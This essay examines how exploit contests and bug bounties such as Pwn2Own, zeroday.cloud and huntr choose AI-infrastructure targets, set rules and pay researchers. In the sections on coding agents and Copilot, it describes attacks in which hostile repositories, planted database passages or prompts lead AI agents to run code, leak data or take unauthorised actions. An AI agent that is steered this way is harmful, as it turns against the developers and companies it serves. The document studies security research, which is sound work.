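# How prize-based exploit competitions shape vulnerability discovery in AI infrastructure

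## Exploit contests, bug bounties and the software that runs AI models

An exploit contest is a scheduled event at which security researchers attack listed products live, under fixed rules, and win money for each attack that works. The best known is Pwn2Own, run by the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme through which the security company Trend Micro (now branded TrendAI) buys reports of software flaws. For most of its history Pwn2Own concentrated on browsers, operating systems and phones. Since 2025 its targets have also included AI infrastructure, the software that stores, serves, connects and accelerates AI models. At the most recent edition, in Ireland in October 2026, contestants earned $1,262,000 for 98 previously unknown flaws, as Gibson reported in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (2026).

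Many software companies also pay for such reports year-round through standing bounties. Both schemes are based on the expectation that money leads people to report flaws that would otherwise remain in a product until an attacker found them.

### The basic terms

Suppose a company's chatbot saves users' documents under whatever file names they supply. The programmer overlooked that a file name can include a path to another folder. A stranger uses such a name to save a document in the chatbot's plug-in folder. The chatbot then loads the document as a plug-in and runs the stranger's instructions on the company's machine.

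The missing check on file names is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. The script that sends the doctored document is an exploit. It achieves arbitrary code execution, which means the machine runs instructions the attacker chose.

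A careful company would have run the chatbot in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. The stranger's code would still run, but it could do little until the stranger found a second flaw that let it out. The Zero Day Initiative's rules for the October 2026 contest normally require an entry to make the target run arbitrary instructions and, where there is a sandbox, to escape it completely.

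A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the people who could fix it do not know about it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is looser. Its entry for *zero day attack* refers only to a "previously unknown" vulnerability, without specifying to whom it must be unknown. Pwn2Own requires that nobody has published the flaw or reported it to the vendor or the organiser, so a flaw that a criminal group had been quietly using for a year would still qualify.

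Once a flaw becomes public, it usually receives a CVE identifier from a shared international catalogue that holds one record per vulnerability. CVE-2024-6707, for example, refers to a flaw in Open WebUI, a popular chat interface for self-hosted models, that let attackers upload arbitrary files and so perhaps run commands, much as in the invented case above. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, often the vendors themselves, assign the identifiers. People who count vulnerabilities generally count CVEs, so their totals leave out flaws that nobody reports, and a single contest entry that strings four flaws together can add four to the count.

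### What a request passes through

An AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that runs on a developer's computer. It reads a project's files, sends text to a model, and carries out the edits and commands that the model proposes. An attacker who finds a flaw in how the agent handles files can plant a malicious file in a project that the agent opens, and so run code with the developer's permissions. That puts source code, passwords and access keys within reach. Pwn2Own pays for flaws in the agent's software, not for prompts that only make the model misbehave.

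The agent sends the request to a gateway. LiteLLM is a common one. A gateway gives a company a single address for many models, checks who is making each request, and forwards it to the right model. To do so, it holds the company's keys to paid model services, and all the traffic passes through it. Whoever controls the gateway can spend on those accounts and read the prompts and answers.

The model may need background that was not in its training data, such as the billing system's manual. An application fetches this from a vector database, which stores passages of text alongside lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that a search finds related passages even when the words differ. Chroma is a dedicated vector database, and pgvector is an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL. An intruder who gets into the database can copy the company's private documents or plant false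 passages that the application later feeds to the model.

The request, with its background text attached, now reaches the inference server, the program that loads the trained model into memory, does the computation and returns an answer. vLLM, Ollama and NVIDIA's Triton are inference servers, though Ollama is mostly used by people who run a model on one machine. According to *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), an attacker can delete or steal the models on an unprotected Ollama server, take over its graphics processors for other work and, through at least one known flaw, run code on the machine.

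The server usually runs inside a container, which packages a program with everything it needs and isolates it from the rest of the machine. Containers do not have access to graphics processors by default. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides that access, so it works at the boundary between the container and its host. Under the rules in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* (Childs, 2025), contestants targeting the toolkit had to start inside a container image they had made and execute code on the host operating system. On a cloud machine that several customers share, breaking out of a container this way could expose all of them.

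Much of this software is reachable from the open internet. Using FOFA, a search engine for connected devices, Hou and colleagues had identified 320,102 public services across 15 tools by 20 April 2025, including 155,423 copies of Ollama and 6,077 of vLLM. The total probably overstates the number of AI systems, because it includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks and 4,526 FastAPI pages, which programmers also use for many other purposes.

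Much of Hou and colleagues' concern was about misconfiguration, especially servers that require no password. Contests do not reward finding such errors. In the AI infrastructure category of October 2026, the organiser turned on authentication wherever the product supported it, and entries had to get past it. Contest results are therefore evidence about flaws in the code, which are only one way into a real deployment and perhaps not the most common.

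### Three ways of paying for a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw in one of these products can report it to the vendor. If the vendor has a standing bounty, it pays for the report, often through an intermediary that handles the paperwork. NVIDIA uses Intigriti; HackerOne and Bugcrowd are larger firms in the same business. Ownership of the report depends on the programme's terms, but typically the researcher gives the vendor the right to use it and agrees to stay silent until the vendor consents to publication. Customers find out later, when a patch appears, and the patch notes sometimes don't mention a security problem.

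The researcher can instead sell the flaw to a third party. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which dates from 2005, is the largest buyer that passes its purchases on to vendors. TechTarget explained that HackerOne and Bugcrowd have the vendors as clients, whereas ZDI buys the flaw from the researcher before reporting it. According to ZDI's *How It Works*, the researcher submits a report, then ZDI's staff reproduce the flaw and make an offer. The report remains the researcher's property unless the researcher accepts. After accepting, the researcher may not offer it to anyone else, and ZDI notifies the vendor.

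Trend Micro pays for flaws in other companies' products because it sells protection against them. Its customers can receive filters that block attacks on a flaw as soon as ZDI has told the vendor about it. In 2024, customers had this protection an average of more than 90 days before the patch, according to Trend Micro's own figures in *About TrendAI™ Zero Day Initiative™ (ZDI)*. Customers do not learn what the flaw is, because the filters carry only a vague description and ZDI encrypts them to prevent reverse engineering, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *Frequently asked questions*. ZDI also promises never to resell a flaw or use it offensively. Some brokers, by contrast, supply flaws to government agencies, in which case the vendor may never hear of them.

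A live contest is the remaining option. At Pwn2Own the organiser pays, sometimes with help from a partner, as when Amazon Web Services co-sponsored the Berlin event of May 2026. Vendors know beforehand which products are targets but not what the contestants have found. A contestant who succeeds must immediately hand over the working exploit and a written explanation of every flaw in it. Both become the organiser's property, and ZDI passes the details to the vendor. This resembles an ordinary sale to ZDI, except that the public learns at once which product was exploited and by whom, but not how.

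A contest entry also takes more work than an ordinary vulnerability report. Childs (2017) pointed out in *Pwn2Own* that vendors accept reports without a working exploit, and that ZDI itself does not always require a full demonstration, while a contest entry has to work from start to finish. He wrote that preparation often takes hundreds of hours. Contestants spend some of that time finding flaws and some making exploits for known flaws work reliably on stage, but only finding flaws can increase the number of vulnerabilities that eventually become public.

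Pwn2Own is no longer the only contest that includes AI infrastructure among its targets. In 2025, the cloud security company Wiz held zeroday.cloud in London, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners. The contest covered the open-source software that cloud and AI services run on, and contestants won $320,000, according to Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI*.

### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day period

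In all three arrangements, the usual next step is coordinated disclosure. The finder or buyer reports the flaw privately to the vendor, which gets a fixed time to prepare a patch before the details are published. The deadline is a compromise, because publishing too early gives attackers the details before users have a fix, while having no deadline lets the vendor put off the repair indefinitely.

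The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* describes ZDI's ordinary procedure. If the vendor does not acknowledge the first message within five business days, ZDI tries again, and after five more it may go through an intermediary. If nobody can reach the vendor, ZDI may publish an advisory 15 business days after the first contact attempt. A vendor that responds has 120 days to produce a fix. If it misses the deadline without a reasonable explanation, ZDI publishes a limited advisory that includes ways for users to protect themselves. The deadline used to be 180 days, and ZDI says, based on its own tracking data, that shortening it helped vendors fix flaws faster. Google's research team Project Zero gives vendors 90 days. If a vendor releases a fix within that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix.

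After Pwn2Own, vendors also have 90 days to issue patches before ZDI publishes the full technical details, according to Trend Micro's statement about the Berlin contest of May 2026. ZDI's general guidance is less clear, since under it contest flaws follow the same process as ordinary submissions, which have a 120-day limit. The 90-day figure seems the safer guide because it was given for an actual contest.

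The 90-day delay ran out in mid-August for the Berlin contest, which opened on 14 May 2026, and ends in the first week of January 2027 for the Irish one. Until the delay ends, outsiders may know which products were exploited and what the organiser paid, but often not what the flaws were, and a count of CVEs will miss some of them.

### From Vancouver to Berlin

Pwn2Own began in April 2007 at CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver. Its organiser, Dragos Ruiu, was frustrated with Apple's response to reports of flaws, and offered two MacBook laptops to anyone who could break into them. Nobody did on the first day. ZDI then added $10,000 for the vulnerability, and Dino Dai Zovi, a researcher in New York who had not planned to compete, found a flaw in Apple's QuickTime overnight. Apple patched it within weeks. Internet News' *Mac Hack Contest Draws Fire* (2007) reported that a Gartner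 analyst, Rich Mogull, objected that vulnerability research in public came with "high risk". ZDI kept widening the contest, adding Windows and Linux laptops in 2008, phones in 2009, virtual machines in 2016, Tesla cars and industrial control systems in 2019, and container software in 2024. In 2025 the spring event moved to the OffensiveCon conference in Berlin and gained its first AI category, with six targets. ZDI divided that category into four the following year: AI databases, coding agents, local inference and NVIDIA products (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*).

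The early contests gave conflicting hints about what prizes accomplish. Dai Zovi went looking for the QuickTime flaw because he could win money and a laptop, and it is hard to say when anyone else would have found it. In 2008, however, the winning attack on Windows used an Adobe Flash flaw that Adobe had already found and was preparing to patch, so it would have been fixed without the contest.

A researcher who goes by flex0geek picked LiteLLM from the target list for the 2026 Berlin contest and built a working attack, but could not get a visa in time, and the rules did not allow remote entries. According to flex0geek's account, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), the LiteLLM flaws went to the company behind LiteLLM, and a set of flaws in NVIDIA's Dynamo, of a kind the contest excluded, went to NVIDIA's standing bounty. The contest seems to have prompted at least the LiteLLM work, so a tally of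 exploits demonstrated on stage would miss part of its influence.

Contests are hard to judge by their results. A list of winning entries records what people found when there was a prize, but not what they or others would have found without one. It therefore can't show whether contests uncover flaws that would have stayed hidden or change only who finds them, where and when.

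## How contests choose their targets

A contest draws researchers only to the products on its list. If the organiser picks software that researchers were about to examine anyway, a later rise in reported flaws is weak evidence that the prize money had any effect, so it matters why a product was listed. The public evidence consists mainly of rules and announcements. The rules are reliable about what was eligible, because organiser and contestants both have to follow them. The announcements give some reasons for the choices, but ZDI also writes them to attract contestants, so the stated reasons may not be the ones that decided the selection.

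### The AI list from 2025 to 2026

The Zero Day Initiative listed six AI targets for the Berlin contest in May 2025. For Berlin in May 2026, it listed 13 AI targets in four categories, out of 31 targets overall. Seven of the 13 returned in Ireland that October, where it put five in a category called AI Infrastructure and two in a category for coding agents.

| Product | What it does | Berlin 2025 | Berlin 2026 | Ireland 2026 |
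|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma | Vector database | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| pgvector | Vector search for PostgreSQL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Redis | In-memory data store with vector search | Yes | No | No |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Commercial database with vector search | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ollama | Runs models, mostly on one machine | Yes | Yes | No |
| llama.cpp | Runs models on ordinary hardware | No | Yes | No |
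| LM Studio | Desktop application for running models | No | Yes | No |
| LiteLLM | Gateway to many models | No | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA Triton | Inference server | Yes | No | No |
| NVIDIA Dynamo | Spreads inference over many machines | No | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Gives containers access to graphics processors | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | Converts models for use in training software | No | Yes | No |
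| Claude Code | Coding agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Codex | Coding agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor | Code editor with a built-in agent | No | Yes | No |

When Childs announced the 2025 category, he said it covered the infrastructure that runs models: vector databases, frameworks for running models, and development toolkits. The 2026 list added agents on a developer's own computer. Outside the AI categories, it also offered a bonus to contestants who achieved code execution in a Microsoft Office application and then made Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, leak data or carry out at least two actions that the user had not authorised.

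ZDI gave no reason in its 2026 announcement for dropping Triton and Redis. NVIDIA launched Dynamo in 2025 as Triton's successor, and ZDI may have dropped Triton for that reason. Redis's removal is harder to explain. One guess is that it never fit the AI category well, since most programmers use it for purposes unrelated to AI.

The Irish list came with slightly more explanation. Childs (2026) wrote in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that ZDI brought the AI targets back because of the community's "enthusiasm" for them in Berlin. That does not explain why ZDI left out six of them. It may have preferred targets that matter to businesses, since it also removed most consumer devices from the contest and kept a few that could affect businesses. Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp often run on one person's computer, whereas LiteLLM and Dynamo tend to serve whole organisations. The Container Toolkit may have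 been dropped because every attack in the AI Infrastructure category had to start from the contestant's laptop, while an attack on the toolkit starts inside a container. Neither reason explains why ZDI dropped Cursor.

### The rival list at zeroday.cloud

According to Wiz's *Introducing zeroday.cloud*, the company's contest targets open-source projects because cloud platforms are built on many of them, a single flaw in one can affect the whole cloud ecosystem, and some have no major bug bounty. Wiz listed 21 targets in six categories. The AI category contained Ollama, vLLM and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit.

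An entry had to take over its target completely. For containers and virtual machines that meant breaking out to the host, and for most other products it meant running code remotely without any user action. Contestants competed on stage at Black Hat Europe in December 2025, with Wiz and some of its cloud partners as judges. The prize pool was about $4.5 million. The top AI prizes were a small part of that, as SecurityWeek reported maximums of $25,000 to $40,000 for each AI product.

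The principle of choosing software without a bounty fits some targets better than others. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit comes from one of the richest companies in the world, which could easily pay for reports itself. The contest's three cloud partners also had an interest in the outcome, because they sell services that depend on such software. One of them, Google, had announced plans to buy Wiz for $32 billion. The absence of a bounty can't have been the only criterion, though that doesn't make the list a bad one.

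ZDI's Berlin contest classed Redis as an AI target, while Wiz's London contest classed it as a database. Wiz also listed PostgreSQL itself, whereas ZDI had listed its pgvector extension. A count of "AI vulnerabilities" based on the contests' category labels would therefore include a Redis flaw from Berlin but omit a similar one from London.

Wiz does not seem to have announced a second edition for 2026. If the contest was a one-off, vLLM has been a target only once across the two series.

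### How huntr chose projects and what it paid

Standing bounty programs also have to choose targets. The platform huntr paid for vulnerability reports on all kinds of open-source software until August 2023, when the AI security company Protect AI bought it. Protect AI then restricted the bounties to AI and machine-learning projects on huntr's own list, and huntr told the maintainers of all other projects that it could no longer support them. Neither that notice nor huntr's later guidelines gave any criterion for listing a project other than a connection with AI.

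Huntr's payments were low by contest standards. *Select your report type* capped them at $1,500 for a flaw in an open-source project and $3,000 for one in a model file format, while Pwn2Own offered prizes of $20,000 to $40,000 for AI products. Early on, huntr offered to multiply a bounty by up to ten if the flaw let an attacker read or change models or training data. Unlike Pwn2Own, it also paid maintainers for fixes.

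Bounty programs drew many reports despite low payments. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) collected 6,427 open-source bounty reports on AI and non-AI software to compare the two groups. By 2026 the volume had become a burden. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued*, reports through huntr "exploded" in number and "imploded" in quality, perhaps because other bounties had closed or because language models had made reports easy to write. The foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects, stopped accepting them.

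Huntr closed its open-source programme to new reports on 30 June 2026, partly to spare maintainers the work of sorting them. Its new owner, Palo Alto Networks, is turning the platform into a series of competitions against simulated AI agents, though the programme for model files remains open for now. The closure removed a source of reports on open-source AI software about six weeks after the Berlin contest and three months before the one in Ireland, which makes it harder to compare vulnerability counts before and after the 2026 contests. A contest could have increased discovery even if the total fell.

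### Which reasons fit the lists

Organisers often mention popularity when describing their targets. Childs wrote in 2026 that ZDI had taken "the most popular choices" among coding agents, and Trend Micro later described Claude Code as "immensely popular". Wiz called vLLM and Ollama the de facto standards for running open-source models. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025), a talk about the first AI category, includes figures that partly support this account. Ollama had about 155,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and Redis had about 72,000, but Triton had only about 10,000. Stars are a poor guide to what companies run, however, and Ventuzelo noted that Triton was used in enterprise deployments.

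Popularity does not explain the changes in the target lists. Redis and Ollama were no longer Pwn2Own targets by October 2026, and vLLM was on none of the three lists, although Hou and colleagues had found thousands of vLLM instances on the open internet. Wide use probably gets a product considered but does not determine whether it is selected.

In 2025, Childs gave a different reason for the category as a whole, saying that AI had raised more questions about its security than any other technology. This explains why ZDI added an AI category that year, but not why it chose Chroma over other vector databases. It also makes the contest's effect harder to measure, because the same concern would have led some researchers to examine AI software even without a prize.

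Employees of a co-sponsor may not compete, so the rules indicate which companies co-sponsored a contest. ZDI barred Tesla's staff from Berlin in 2025 and Amazon Web Services' staff in 2026. In Ireland it barred only Trend Micro's own staff. Tesla cars were targets in Berlin in 2025 but not in 2026, when Tesla was no longer a partner there. However, ZDI may have moved them to its separate automotive contest.

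The influence of Amazon Web Services is better documented. The prize for Firecracker, the company's open-source program for running lightweight virtual machines, rose from $70,000 to $100,000, and Childs wrote that the company's co-sponsorship allowed ZDI to raise it. But Firecracker had already been a target in 2025, before the company sponsored the contest, so the sponsorship did not put it on the list. None of the 13 AI products comes from Amazon Web Services, and neither the rules nor the announcement names any of their makers as a sponsor. Sponsor interest is therefore a poor explanation for the choice of AI products.

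Contests also need targets they can stage. ZDI has to install each target, set it up for each attempt and see the attack succeed within ten minutes. This favours software that runs on a single computer over hosted chatbots, which only their operators control. Even with coding agents, ZDI installs only the program that runs on the developer's machine, while the model usually runs on its maker's servers. Still, these requirements are more likely to rule a product out than to get it chosen. Wiz set up vLLM for a live attempt, so difficulty alone is unlikely to have kept vLLM out of Pwn2Own.

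ZDI also seems to favour products in which it expects contestants to find something. When Childs introduced the Copilot bonus, he noted that Microsoft had just patched a flaw of that type in Excel. The quick return of the AI targets after Berlin fits the same pattern. ZDI had been less sure in 2025, when Childs predicted that some people would enter the AI category but said it might go uncontested.

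Of the reasons for choosing a target, the expectation of finding flaws makes contests' effects hardest to study. If ZDI lists a product because researchers are already finding flaws in it, that product will probably have more disclosures the following year than a similar unlisted product, even if the contest contributes nothing.

### What counts as a flaw

Once a product is on the list, the rules determine which of its weaknesses can win money. In both Berlin contests, every entry had to demonstrate arbitrary code execution. A flaw that let anyone on the network copy every document in a company's vector database without running any code could not win a prize by itself, even though the company would consider it a disaster. For Ireland, the Zero Day Initiative loosened the general requirement and allowed entries that retrieved sensitive information of a kind it would define at registration.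 A later clause in the same rules still requires the execution of arbitrary instructions, so eligibility depended largely on what the organiser agreed with each contestant.

Targets normally run in their default configuration, though ZDI may allow another if it considers that setup normal use. A flaw in an optional feature may therefore not qualify, even if most companies turn it on.

An attack also has to work without a prior login or include a way to bypass it. This excludes, for example, an employee with an ordinary account who finds a way to become an administrator. On some targets, zeroday.cloud also accepted attacks that needed a login, but paid less for them. For the databases Redis, PostgreSQL and MariaDB, Wiz offered $30,000 for such an attack and $100,000 for one that worked without a login. All nine successful database entries earned $30,000, according to Wiz, and an attack on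 the monitoring dashboard Grafana that needed a login earned $10,000. Pwn2Own's condition became stricter during 2026. If a product shipped without a password, contestants in Berlin in May could attack it as shipped. In Ireland in October, they first had to get past authentication that ZDI had turned on.

Contests need more detailed rules for coding agents because these agents are designed to run commands. In Berlin, the Zero Day Initiative required entries to use something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or code repository, to run code outside the agent's sandbox and permissions. It excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, unless they crossed a security boundary. It also excluded attacks that relied on the agent's unsafe modes, its intended functions, or add-ons not included with the product.

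The Irish rules were narrower. ZDI no longer accepted prompts that get a model to take malicious actions, and it asked that any prompt in an entry work regardless of the model. It also listed features of Git, the version-control program most developers use, as intended functionality. Git can automatically run scripts called hooks, for example when someone saves a change. A contestant could use a hook to show that code had run, but first had to find a separate flaw in the agent.

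The permitted scenarios now depended largely on whether the user had marked the agent's working folder as trusted. In one, the agent opened a repository that the user had not yet trusted, and the attack had to succeed before the user answered the trust prompt. In another, the agent was already working in a trusted folder, and the contestant could give it only ordinary, harmless instructions within a single session. Childs said that ZDI had recently updated the category, but did not say whether entries relying on hooks or manipulative prompts had appeared in Berlin.

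Two exclusions applied only to Megatron Bridge. Contestants could not win its prize with an attack that put hostile code in a pickle file or that needed the setting trust_remote_code switched on. Pickle is a Python format for saving data, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it, a risk Python's documentation warns about. The trust_remote_code setting, common in machine-learning software, lets a program run code packaged with a model.

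### Objections to the exclusions, and reasons for them

Attackers have no reason to respect the limits that contests set. People download models from strangers, leave servers without passwords and connect agents to outside tools. An attacker who can get in by one of these routes doesn't need a sandbox escape, so a product might go through several contests without being exploited and still be easy to abuse in practice.

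A narrow scope can leave a serious flaw without a buyer, as a case from December 2025 shows. The Zero Day Initiative's (ZDI) *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) describes a flaw in smolagents, a library for building AI agents, that let an attacker run code remotely, without logging in, by supplying malicious pickle data. ZDI submitted the flaw to an outside bounty programme, which rejected it the next day as out of scope. The vendor closed the case as a duplicate of another report, and ZDI published an advisory with no patch available. Three months later, ZDI itself excluded pickle flaws from the Megatron Bridge prize.

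The two positions differ partly because of who supplies the data. With smolagents, an outsider could send dangerous data to a running service, whereas the user of a conversion library such as Megatron Bridge generally chooses which file to load. Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* made a similar distinction. They usually classed pickle loading in a local library as informational, but made an exception for libraries with a built-in server through which remote users could upload a file and run code. For model files, Huntr's *New top bounty* offered up to $1,500 for pickle flaws and up to $3,000 for flaws in other formats. A weakness that counts as documented behaviour under one scheme can therefore earn a bounty under another, even on the same platform.

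The argument for exclusions rests partly on who is responsible for a risk. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar*, many reports to the company's bounty describe harm to a user who opens a malicious repository. These reports are often accurate, but GitHub argues that they mistake where the security boundary lies, because users are responsible for deciding which code to trust. A vendor that paid for each report would be paying repeatedly for a risk it already knows about and may not intend to remove.

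This argument is persuasive for pickle files and Git hooks, which do what their documentation describes. It is weaker for coding agents, since developers use them partly to inspect code they have not yet read. Pwn2Own's rules partly account for this by allowing an attack to start from a hostile repository and testing whether the agent still waits for permission as promised.

Contests also choose targets by how easily attacks can be judged. On stage, a judge needs to see within minutes whether an attack has worked. Code running outside a sandbox is easy to verify, but a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and people can disagree about whether the answer was harmful. Huntr's new competitions deal with this by recording every interaction with a simulated agent and scoring it automatically, and contestants are advised to "focus on the prompts". A competition can therefore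 pay for prompt attacks if it is designed around them, whereas Pwn2Own's rules suit flaws that a vendor can fix by changing code.

Researchers may still report flaws that a contest excludes. For example, flex0geek submitted to NVIDIA's standing bounty the Dynamo flaws that were unusable at Pwn2Own. Researchers have less reason to write up excluded flaws in projects without such a bounty, which now include many that huntr used to cover.

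### What the documents leave out

Much of the selection happens in private. ZDI gives contestants the exact versions and configurations when they register, decides at that point which interactions with a coding agent to allow, and can change the rules without notice. NVIDIA may have asked for the Megatron Bridge exclusions, or ZDI may have added them to avoid many identical entries; the rules don't show which. It is also not public whether any vendor lobbied to have its product included or left out.

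If ZDI published the products it considered and rejected, researchers could compare disclosures in products that narrowly made the list with disclosures in those that narrowly missed it. This would help separate the contest's effect from that of the popularity that made both groups candidates. Without the shortlist, outsiders have to guess which products narrowly missed. vLLM is a possible but imperfect comparison. It is well known and was on none of Pwn2Own's three AI lists, but it was a target at another prize contest, zeroday.cloud, in December 2025.

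## How prize rules steer researchers' effort

Once a product is on a contest's list, the payment rules affect how long researchers work on it, when they stop looking and when they tell the vendor. ZDI publishes its rules and prizes, and after each contest it publishes what it paid for each entry, so outsiders can work out which behaviour pays best. This only predicts how researchers behave. They are also motivated by reputation and curiosity, and the calculations depend on unpublished figures, especially the weeks of work behind an entry.

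### How Pwn2Own pays

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) drew the order of attempts at random the day before its May 2026 contest in Berlin. The first contestant to break a target won the full prize. Under ZDI's rules, the contest for that category then ends unless the organiser offers a further prize. In practice, ZDI lets the others take their turns and pays them less. Childs warned in March that later rounds "go down in value", but he gave no amounts.

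Five contestants broke Windows 11. The first earned the full $30,000 prize, the second and third earned half that ($15,000 each), and the fourth and fifth earned a quarter ($7,500 each), according to the results Childs posted after days one, two and three.

eWeek's *HP TippingPoint Zero Day Initiative Modifies Pwn2Own Rules* described Pwn2Own's older format as winner-take-all, since a target closed as soon as one researcher had broken it. The organisers introduced a points system for the 2012 contest so that everyone got a turn.

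If an entry uses a flaw that the vendor or ZDI already knew about, the rules let ZDI reduce the prize by an amount it chooses. Most of the Berlin payments for such collisions were half of what a clean entry would have earned at that point. A collision on Claude Code earned $20,000 when nobody had yet won the full $40,000. One on Codex earned $10,000 after another team's clean win, and one on Megatron Bridge earned $2,500 after three clean wins. Two payments don't fit this pattern, including $8,000 for a collision on LiteLLM. When only one of an entry's flaws was already known, ZDI paid a larger share, such as $28,000 of a possible $40,000 for Ollama.

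After a collision, the full prize apparently remains available to later contestants. In Ventuzelo's list of the 2025 results, two contestants earned $15,000 each for collisions on Triton, and the next day Qrious Secure earned $30,000 for a clean attack on it.

Each contestant gets three ten-minute attempts within half an hour. If every attempt has an independent chance *q* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *q*)³, so an exploit that works half the time would succeed on stage in seven cases out of eight. But failures are often not independent. For example, an exploit written for a slightly different version will probably fail all three times. Contestants therefore test heavily. flex0geek ran the LiteLLM attack 120 times in a row without a failure, and nearly every run took less than a second. BerriAI, which makes LiteLLM, did not need such a reliable exploit to fix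 the flaws.

ZDI pays for a working attack, regardless of how many flaws it uses. STARLabs chained five flaws to break LM Studio and Compass Security used one to break Codex, and each team earned $40,000. A contestant may enter each target only once, and each flaw counts only once in the whole contest. The limit on reusing flaws matters for AI infrastructure because the products share code. When Ventuzelo's company, FuzzingLabs, audited Ollama in 2025, it found some of the flaws in llama.cpp, which Ollama relied on to run models. Both products were $40,000 targets in Berlin in 2026, but a flaw in the shared code could have won only one of the prizes.

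Contestants also earn one point per $10,000 of prize money. Points generally don't shrink in later rounds, so a team with a bad draw can still win the overall title, Master of Pwn. The winner also receives reward points in the Zero Day Initiative's own programme, valued at $25,000 in the rules for Ireland. Anyone who withdraws an entry after the contest starts loses half of that entry's points. This penalty does little to deter contestants who have no hope of the title, because they lose no cash by withdrawing.

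The exploit and the written report become ZDI's property, so a winner gives up the chance to sell the attack elsewhere. The report only has to cover the flaws used in the entry, so a contestant who found ten and used two doesn't have to describe the other eight.

### The price list

The table below lists the prizes for a first, clean success in Berlin in May 2026. Its lower half covers a selection of products from the other categories.

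| Target | Type | Full prize |
|---|---|---|
| Chroma, Megatron Bridge | AI | $20,000 |
| pgvector, Cursor | AI | $30,000 |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database, Claude Code, Codex, Ollama, LiteLLM, LM Studio, llama.cpp, Dynamo | AI | $40,000 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | AI | $40,000 in the March rules, $50,000 at the contest |
| Windows 11 (gaining higher privileges) | Operating system | $30,000 |
| Microsoft SharePoint | Server | $100,000 |
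| VMware ESXi | Virtualisation | $150,000 |
| Chrome or Edge (with sandbox escape) | Browser | $175,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange | Server | $200,000 |
| Microsoft Hyper-V | Virtualisation | $250,000 |

The 13 AI prizes in the March rules totaled $460,000, about as much as the Exchange and Hyper-V prizes combined. ZDI kept the same prizes for the seven AI products that returned in Ireland in October, where the top prize for a phone was $300,000.

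The Container Toolkit's prize rose from $40,000 and four points to $50,000 and five points between March and May. Childs's schedule, published the day before the contest, listed the higher figures. The first winner received $50,000 and the next $25,000, so the higher prize was not an error in the schedule.

ZDI has not published a reason, but the most likely one is money from NVIDIA. In March, Childs named only Amazon Web Services as a partner, but Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ Zero Day Initiative™ Leads Industry Remediation at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) described NVIDIA as a first-time sponsor that brought "its own category of products" to the event. ZDI had already used Amazon's sponsorship to raise the prize for Firecracker, and it may have done the same with NVIDIA's. However, the prize for Megatron Bridge stayed at $20,000, so sponsorship did not raise every prize in the category.

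If NVIDIA did bring its own category, its sponsorship may explain why ZDI put three NVIDIA products on the target list, although the Container Toolkit had already been a target the year before.

### What an entry is worth

Exchange paid five times as much as LiteLLM, but that alone doesn't make it the better choice. A researcher also has to consider the chance of success, the competition and the time. The expected payoff of an entry is

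chance the exploit works × (chance of no collision × average clean payment + chance of a collision × collision payment).

Suppose three contestants go after a $40,000 AI prize. The probabilities and working time here are illustrative assumptions. Each exploit has a 0.8 probability of working on stage. A working exploit has a 0.3 probability of colliding, in which case it earns $10,000. Without a collision, the first success earns the full prize and later ones earn half. If every earlier rival succeeds, a contestant who is equally likely to go first, second or third can expect ($40,000 + $20,000 + $20,000) ÷ 3, or about $26,700, for a working exploit that doesn't collide. The entry is then worth 0.8 × (0.7 × $26,700 + 0.3 × $10,000), or about $17,300. If it took two weeks to prepare, that is about $8,700 a week.

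Now suppose a single contestant attacks a $200,000 server product. The exploit works half the time, with a 0.1 chance of a collision that pays $50,000. The entry's expected value is 0.5 × (0.9 × $200,000 + 0.1 × $50,000), or $92,500. Over twenty weeks of work, that is about $4,600 a week, roughly half the rate for the AI product.

The assumption about rivals is slightly pessimistic, though other assumptions affect the estimate much more. If rivals' exploits also fail one time in five, the AI entry is worth about $18,200. If, in addition, a rival's collision leaves the full prize unclaimed, as seems to have happened for Triton, the entry is worth about $19,700.

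| Entry | Expected payoff | Weeks | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI product, as above | $17,300 | 2 | $8,700 |
| AI product, but four weeks' work | $17,300 | 4 | $4,300 |
| AI product, only the first success paid | $8,300 | 2 | $4,100 |
| AI product, ten entrants, collision chance 0.6, a quarter of the prize from the fourth success on | $9,600 | 2 | $4,800 |
| Server product, as above | $92,500 | 20 | $4,600 |
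| Server product, but ten weeks' work | $92,500 | 10 | $9,300 |
| Server product, but works nine times in ten | $166,500 | 20 | $8,300 |

The AI product loses its lead if it takes more than about 3.7 weeks, and two weeks may well be too few. flex0geek says work began in early March and the LiteLLM attack was running by 25 March, about three weeks later, with some of that time spent on Dynamo. Childs mentioned hundreds of hours in 2017, which means at least five weeks of full-time work, but that was before AI targets and before coding agents could help. Published working times cover too few entries to settle the question.

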